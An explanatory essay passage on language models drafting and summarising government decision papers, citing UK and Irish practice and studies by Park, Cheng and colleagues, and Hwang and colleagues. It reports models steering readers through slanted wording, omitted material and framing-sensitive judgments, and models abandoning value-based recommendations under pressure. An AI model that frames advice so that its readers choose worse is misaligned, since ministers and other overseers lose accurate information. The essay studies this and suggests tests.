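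In 2017 a committee of MPs proposed a stronger rule, under which the cabinet secretary, Britain's most senior civil servant, could demand a written instruction from a prime minister who wanted to bypass proper procedure. The heads of government departments already have this power over spending. If a minister orders a payment that the department's head considers improper or poor value, the official can ask for the order in writing, and the minister must then take responsibility for it openly. The government rejected the proposal, so a prime minister can still decide on war with a few colleagues and leave the rest of the cabinet without the full advice.

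## AI systems that draft decision papers

Most rules for decision papers assume that officials write them. Archer Lerch, for instance, wanted a staff officer to ask himself whether he would stake his reputation on the paper. Officials in several governments now get help from large language models, programs that are trained on huge amounts of text and write replies to typed requests. An official can ask one to suggest ways to keep an island connected, write a first draft of the ferry memo, or summarize forty pages from the finance department in half a page. People have steered decisions at all of these stages, and a model might too.

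### What British officials use

The British government's Incubator for AI, which builds software for civil servants, made a tool called Redbox. At its peak, thousands of officials used it to summarise documents and draft briefing notes, according to Neowin's *UK government says AI has been successful so far*. The government retired Redbox in December 2025 because the Microsoft packages it had already bought included similar tools.

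By then the Department for Business and Trade was running its own version. *DBT*, an official record published in October 2025, describes how it worked. Officials uploaded documents, which the software split into passages. When an official asked a question, the software found the passages closest in meaning and passed them to Claude 3 Sonnet, a model made by the American company Anthropic, which wrote a reply with citations. About 200 people were in the trial in February 2025, and about 50 used the tool on a given day. The department told them to check every reply and left all decisions to people. It also acknowledged that the replies "may influence and shape the decision-making process", because the tool selects and presents the information.

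The department now calls its tool DBT Assist. *From Redbox to DBT Assist* (Dennen and Chernbumroong, 2026) describes the tool's Submissions Checker, which comments on papers before they go to ministers. A policy adviser quoted there said that it challenges the clarity of the argument and the evidence, and called it "an independent pair of eyes". A minister's private office does some of the same work when it sends back a muddled draft. However, the praise comes from a department blog about its own product, and a clear memo can still steer a minister by offering one sensible option and two absurd ones.

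In *The silent coup*, Dunn (2026) reports that language models also summarise ministers' briefings, and that the government used AI to analyse departments' bids for money in the Spending Review of June 2025. Officials told him that an act of parliament included text written by a model. Most of his sources asked not to be named, and he argues that Britain is handing power to foreign technology companies. Analysing a bid could mean anything from extracting its costs to judging its merits, and software that judged merits would be doing part of the Treasury's job.

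### How much officials use it

The UK government's *Civil Service People Survey 2025* (2026) had 343,961 replies from 102 organisations. In the median organisation, 27% of staff thought AI saved them at least an hour a week. Among the main departments, the share ranged from 22% at the tax authority to 57% at the science and technology department. HeadTopics' *Whitehall AI Survey Reveals Civil Servant Usage Amid Speechwriter Controversy* gives 54% for the business department and 50% for the Treasury. Departments that mostly write policy papers seem to save more time than those that mostly process taxes and benefits, although the survey did not cover what people used AI for.

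People were estimating their own savings, and closer studies have been less encouraging. HeadTopics, a news aggregator, reports that officials in the Department for Business and Trade's study of Redbox did research faster with it but took longer to analyse data. HeadTopics is a weak source, since its article about a November 2026 speech describes survey results from that February as a week old. But the department found something similar when it gave 1,000 staff Microsoft's Copilot, another AI assistant. According to Civil Service World's *Copilot* (2025), the tool saved the most time on written work, some other tasks took longer, and the evaluation found no evidence of higher productivity. Even these results are uncertain, because only 32% of participants completed the diary that supplied most of the data.

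Ministers told the UK Parliament that a larger trial in 12 departments saved participants an average of 26 minutes a day. That is more than two hours a week, which is hard to reconcile with a survey in which most people did not report saving even one hour. The trial's 20,000 participants also estimated their own savings (Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, 2025).

In December 2026 *The Telegraph* used Pangram, a program that detects AI writing, to check 260 documents that British departments had published over four months. According to the Russian newspaper *Argumenty i Fakty*, Pangram judged 7% of the documents, or about 18, to be wholly or partly written by AI. It put the share of AI text in one defence ministry paper at 85%.

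Pangram's makers have claimed that it wrongly flags human writing 0.01% of the time, according to Mint's *Is AI writing taking over Westminster?*, and more recently one time in 24,000, according to The Economist's *AI-written speeches are taking over politics*. Even at the higher rate, 260 human-written documents would produce only 0.026 false alarms on average. Researchers at the University of Chicago found a "near-zero" error rate on longer texts. *The Economist* also ran Pangram on parliamentary speeches, and it flagged very few from before the release of ChatGPT in 2022, when hardly anyone could have used a chatbot to write one. So most of the 18 documents probably contain AI text. The true share could be higher than 7%, because the company's rates do not cover AI text that passes as human.

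A detector also cannot show who chose the content. Pangram flagged a manifesto by Mainstream, a group in the Labour Party, as mostly written by AI. Mainstream replied that one author had used a model to copy-edit sections that people had drafted. The 260 documents were also all published. Private submissions to ministers might contain more AI text because fewer people will read them, or less because officials are more careful with secret material.

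### Ireland's limits

In April 2026 Simon Harris, Ireland's finance minister, told parliament that his department's interim strategy was not to use AI to generate official content such as "memos for Government", the papers that ministers bring to the Irish cabinet. Staff could use it only as an aid. The Irish Times collected his answer and other ministers' answers to similar questions from a Labour member.

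| Department | Rule on official papers |
|---|---|
| Finance | AI may help but should not generate memos for Government |
| Public expenditure | AI may help with background research but not write material for memos |
| Enterprise | AI may write initial drafts and support decision-making, and staff answer for the result and must be transparent about significant use |
| Transport | AI may write first drafts of some documents, which staff review and edit |
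| Children | AI may draft only with human oversight, and staff must disclose its use |
| Agriculture | No AI for policy documents |

These departments send papers to the same cabinet, so a minister could read a memo that began as a chatbot's draft right after one that a person wrote from scratch. Only the enterprise and children's departments mentioned a duty to be open about using a chatbot.

The stricter rules limit the use of AI in writing a memo's text but not in background research. An official in the public expenditure department may ask a chatbot how other countries connect their islands, pick three options from its answer, and write every word of the memo herself. She will have followed the rules, even though all the minister's options came from the chatbot.

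### Which options a model offers

A model could make staff less likely to leave out an option without considering it. The British scientists who told Heather Hallett that they had no time to look beyond influenza could have used one to list other threats in a few seconds. Park (2026), in *Behavioural feasible set*, sees this as one advantage of AI advisers, since staff would otherwise have to search for each alternative. But somebody still has to develop an option before a minister can choose it, and a model may keep favouring the same kind of answer.

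Park, who works at the Bank for International Settlements, tested this with 20 business decisions. Each had two defensible options, one that fitted the values companies train their models to follow, such as safety and honesty, and one that served a legitimate business aim. In one scenario, contamination at a food factory was below the legal limit but rising, and the firm could halt production or continue with monitoring. Park put each question to a model 50 times without pressure and 50 times under each of three kinds of pressure: a duty to shareholders, looming bankruptcy and competition from rivals. Park counted a recommendation as reversed if the model usually chose the value-based option without pressure but chose it less than half the time under pressure.

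| Model | Decisions where it favoured the value-based option at first | Cases in which pressure reversed this |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, before its maker's final training | 10 of 20 | 20 of 30 (66.7%) |
| Llama 3.1, after that training | 19 of 20 | 5 of 57 (8.8%) |
| gpt-5-mini | 20 of 20 | 15 of 60 (25.0%) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20 of 20 | 1 of 60 (1.7%) |

The two versions of Meta's Llama model are the most informative because they differ only in their final training, which companies use to make a model follow instructions and behave as they want. That training made the recommendation much harder to change.

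This firmness is often good. A human safety officer might also insist on stopping the production line whatever the shareholders wanted, and neither gpt-5-mini nor Claude gave way in any of the scenarios about physical safety or honesty. They differed more on the welfare of third parties, where gpt-5-mini gave way under pressure in 78% of cases and Claude in 11%. So the advice a department gets may depend on which company's model it buys, without anybody having discussed the difference.

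Park also calculates how far a model would have to shift before it was evenly split between the options:

shift = −½ × ln[4 × p × (1 − p)]

Here p is the share of answers that favour the usual option without pressure. The shift is 0.51 when p is 90% and 1.61 when p is 99%. The two models look almost the same to a user who asks once, but the second is about three times as far from changing its recommendation. In Park's tests of the trained Llama, pressure reversed two of the four decisions with a shift below 0.3 and none of the nine with a shift above 1. The sample is small, but a department could check its own model in the same way, by asking it a question many times before relying on the answer.

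The experiment tested only what models recommend. Claude might have described both options fairly if Park had asked it for a memo. The experiment is therefore evidence that a model can stick to one recommendation when circumstances change, but not that models leave options out.

Models also differed in whose interests they put first. Park asked the two versions of Llama to rank five groups in eight business decisions, such as how to cut costs. After the final training, the model put shareholders first 28% of the time, down from 69%, and customers first 42% of the time, up from 8%. If ferry memos always started with the islanders and ended with the taxpayers, they might steer ministers in the same direction each time.

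### The middle course

None of these tests covers the favoured middle option, because Park gave the models only two choices. Models might be expected to produce one, since they learn from human writing, which includes plenty of policy papers with a moderate course between two extremes. An official who asks for three options and a recommendation might well get the half-rate subsidy listed second. The compromise effect could then influence the minister as it would with a human drafter, since it depends on the list and not on who wrote it.

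A department could test fairly easily whether a model favors the middle option. It could give the model a hundred past questions, ask for three options and a recommendation on each, and count how often it recommended the middle one. It would also need to compare those recommendations with the ones experienced officials had made, because the middle option is sometimes right.

### Wording and omission

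The evidence on wording is better, though it comes from medicine. In *Characterizing Rhetorical Misalignment in Decision-Making with Language Models*, Cheng, Chan and colleagues (2026) recruited 162 people who reported medical training or clinical experience and gave each about six questions from the American medical licensing exam. Participants answered, read an analysis by one of eight models, and could then change their answer.

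The models changed their answers 27.58% of the time on average, usually for the better. Overall accuracy rose from 45.7% to 57.5%, but in 2.81% of cases the models replaced a right answer with a wrong one.

| Model | Wrong answer changed to right | Right answer changed to wrong |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 25.6% | 2.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 20.0% | 0.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 22.2% | 3.7% |
| Tülu 3 (a small open model, SFT version) | 15.1% | 6.6% |

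Some of the harm came from the models' mistakes, since their answers were wrong in 35% of the trials. Among people who began with the right answer, 10.3% abandoned it after reading an analysis that reached a wrong one, but 5.6% abandoned it even when the analysis agreed with them. One participant had reasoned correctly that a patient with earwax needed no treatment because he could hear well. The AI wrote that the wax "may be contributing to undiagnosed hearing loss", and the participant switched. The AI's sentence is technically accurate, but it drew attention to an unlikely harm. A ferry memo that mentions what might happen in a once-in-a-century storm could have the same effect.

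Cheng and colleagues use the term rhetorical misalignment for wording that leaves a reader worse off than if she had made the best use of the same information. Suppose that handing the ferry to a private company is worth 4 to the minister if it works and costs her 6 if it fails, and that the facts in the draft imply an even chance. On average she would lose 1:

0.5 × 4 − 0.5 × 6 = −1

She should keep the present service, which is worth 0. But if the draft's confident tone makes her think the chance is 70%, she will expect to gain 1 by handing the ferry over, and will do so.

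0.7 × 4 − 0.3 × 6 = 1

She is then worse off by 1 on average, although nothing in the draft was false.

The medical experiment does not isolate the effect of wording, because the analyses also differed in content. Cheng and colleagues therefore ran simulations that kept the information the same and changed only the language. The wording still affected the choices, but the readers were other language models, so the result is weak evidence of how ministers would respond.

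These studies did not measure omission. The business department's Redbox could leave out relevant material because the software passed on only passages that were similar enough to the question. The team set a high threshold, 0.65 on a scale where 1 is the closest match, to keep out irrelevant material. An official who asked how much a scheme like Robodebt would save might therefore have received every passage about savings but not the sentence about changing the law. The citations would let her check the claims in the reply, but would not show her that the sentence was missing.

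### The summary on top

A model that summarises other people's papers for a minister is in the position McGeorge Bundy held under Lyndon Johnson. It reads everything first, and the minister may read only its summary. Bundy could judge a paper well even if its prose was somewhat slanted, but it is less clear that a model can.

In *Framing Matters*, Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested this by having the models make the decisions. They assembled 24,070 dilemmas about moral choices, medical triage, American court cases and conflicting personal obligations, each with two options. After recording which option a model chose, they rewrote the text to favour the other without changing the facts. The rewrites emphasised values that supported that option, described its effects as immediate and the other's as distant, or described it more vividly. For comparison, they also reworded the text without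 slanting it. The table gives the range of average results for three small open models.

| Change to the text | Decisions changed by the slanted version | Decisions changed by neutral rewording |
|---|---|---|
| Values that favour the other option | 36.3–47.2% | 18.0–21.5% |
| Immediate against distant effects | 23.0–37.9% | 15.9–23.3% |
| More vivid description | 8.6–17.4% | 11.3–18.5% |

Hwang and colleagues found that slanted versions changed 28.6% of decisions on average. Much of that is ordinary instability, since neutral rewording alone changed between about a ninth and a quarter of decisions. The extra effect of slant is large for values, smaller for timing, and absent for vividness. Some of the value-based rewriting may have changed the meaning as well as the tone. In one example, "a post with harmful ideology" became "a contested idea raising an open debate", which a reader could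 fairly take as a different claim about the post. Hwang and colleagues report the same patterns in larger models and in commercial ones.

If the Treasury let a model judge the bids in a spending review, departments would have a reason to learn which words it responded to. Bids would compete partly on phrasing, and ministers reading the model's summary would not see the phrasing that had helped a bid succeed. Telling the model to be objective may not help, since Hwang and colleagues found that such instructions made the problem worse. Their own method, which adjusts the model's internal calculations, did reduce the problem, but a department that rents a commercial model usually cannot access those calculations.

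Park found models hard to sway, while Hwang and colleagues found them easy to sway, even though both tested the same trained version of Llama. The likely reason is that they asked different kinds of questions. Park's decisions pitted a business aim against something like safety or honesty, where the model's maker had trained it to take a side. Many of Hwang's dilemmas had no such favoured answer. Most ministerial decisions, such as how much to pay for a ferry, are probably more like Hwang's, so a model that is firm about contaminated food may still be swayed by how a department words its case.

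### Whether readers discount it

Barack Obama distrusted the generals' troop numbers because he knew what the generals wanted, but the participants in the medical study had no such reason to distrust the AI. Cheng and colleagues classified participants' explanations for changing an answer, and 58.9% of these showed deference to the AI as an expert or reliable source.

But participants often discounted AI advice that was better than their own judgment. Among those who began with a wrong answer and then read an AI analysis with the right one, only 36.4% switched to it. Participants scored 57.5%, but they would have scored 65% if they had all copied the AI.

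Ministers might be warier than this, because they are used to advice from people with something to gain, or less wary, because a machine seems to have no department to defend. They also may not know that a model was involved. If a submission has an official's name on it, a minister will allow for that official's habits and interests, not the model's.

### What changes when a model writes

When Catherine Holmes investigated Robodebt, she could ask who had known that the proposal was misleading and why they had kept quiet. If a model drafted the paper, there may be nobody who can answer such questions. The official who signed it may not have noticed that an option was missing, and the company that trained the model never considered that particular decision. People also often steer decisions without meaning to, as when the Joint Chiefs told Kennedy in 1961 that the Bay of Pigs plan had "a fair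 chance" of success. But an official who learns that his wording misled a president can explain what he meant and write differently next time, while a model will probably write the same way for the next official who asks.

Park argues that a system that proposes the options and frames the trade-offs can gain real authority even if managers still sign everything. In a government, one company's model could have that position in many departments at once. Jerry Jones sent each draft to an office that was likely to oppose it, which worked because the offices thought differently. Suppose two reviewers each miss a serious flaw one time in five. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss it 4% of the time (0.2 × 0.2), but if they rely on the same model, both could miss it up to 20% of the time. Giving the reviewing office a different company's model would restore some of the independence, since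 Park's commercial models did not give way on the same questions.

A model's work may never go through clearance. If the minister's private office has a model condense a cleared paper to half a page, the people who wrote the paper will not see the summary, just as George Ball might not have seen Bundy's advice to reject his proposal. Because a summary takes almost no effort to produce, every paper in the minister's box could have one.

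Repetition is an advantage that human drafters do not offer. Nobody could ask Richard Bissell to write his paper on Cuba twenty times and compare the versions. A private secretary can do this with a model in a few minutes. Suppose that a bridge appears in only one in ten of the model's lists of options for the islands. A single list will omit it 90% of the time, but the chance that at least one of twenty lists includes it is

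1 − 0.9²⁰ = 0.88

The secretary would then know to ask why the bridge was missing from the memo. This fails if the model never suggests a bridge, and some of its habits may be that strong. In 59 of Claude's 60 cases under pressure, Park never got the other option in 50 attempts. In such cases, asking another company's model or an islander would be more useful than asking the same model for twenty more lists.

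Using a model can also leave a record of options that staff would otherwise have discarded in conversation. The Department for Business and Trade kept a copy of every exchange with its Redbox tool, and staff with permission could consult these copies. If an official asked Redbox for options and left one out of her advice to the minister, the omitted option would still be on file.
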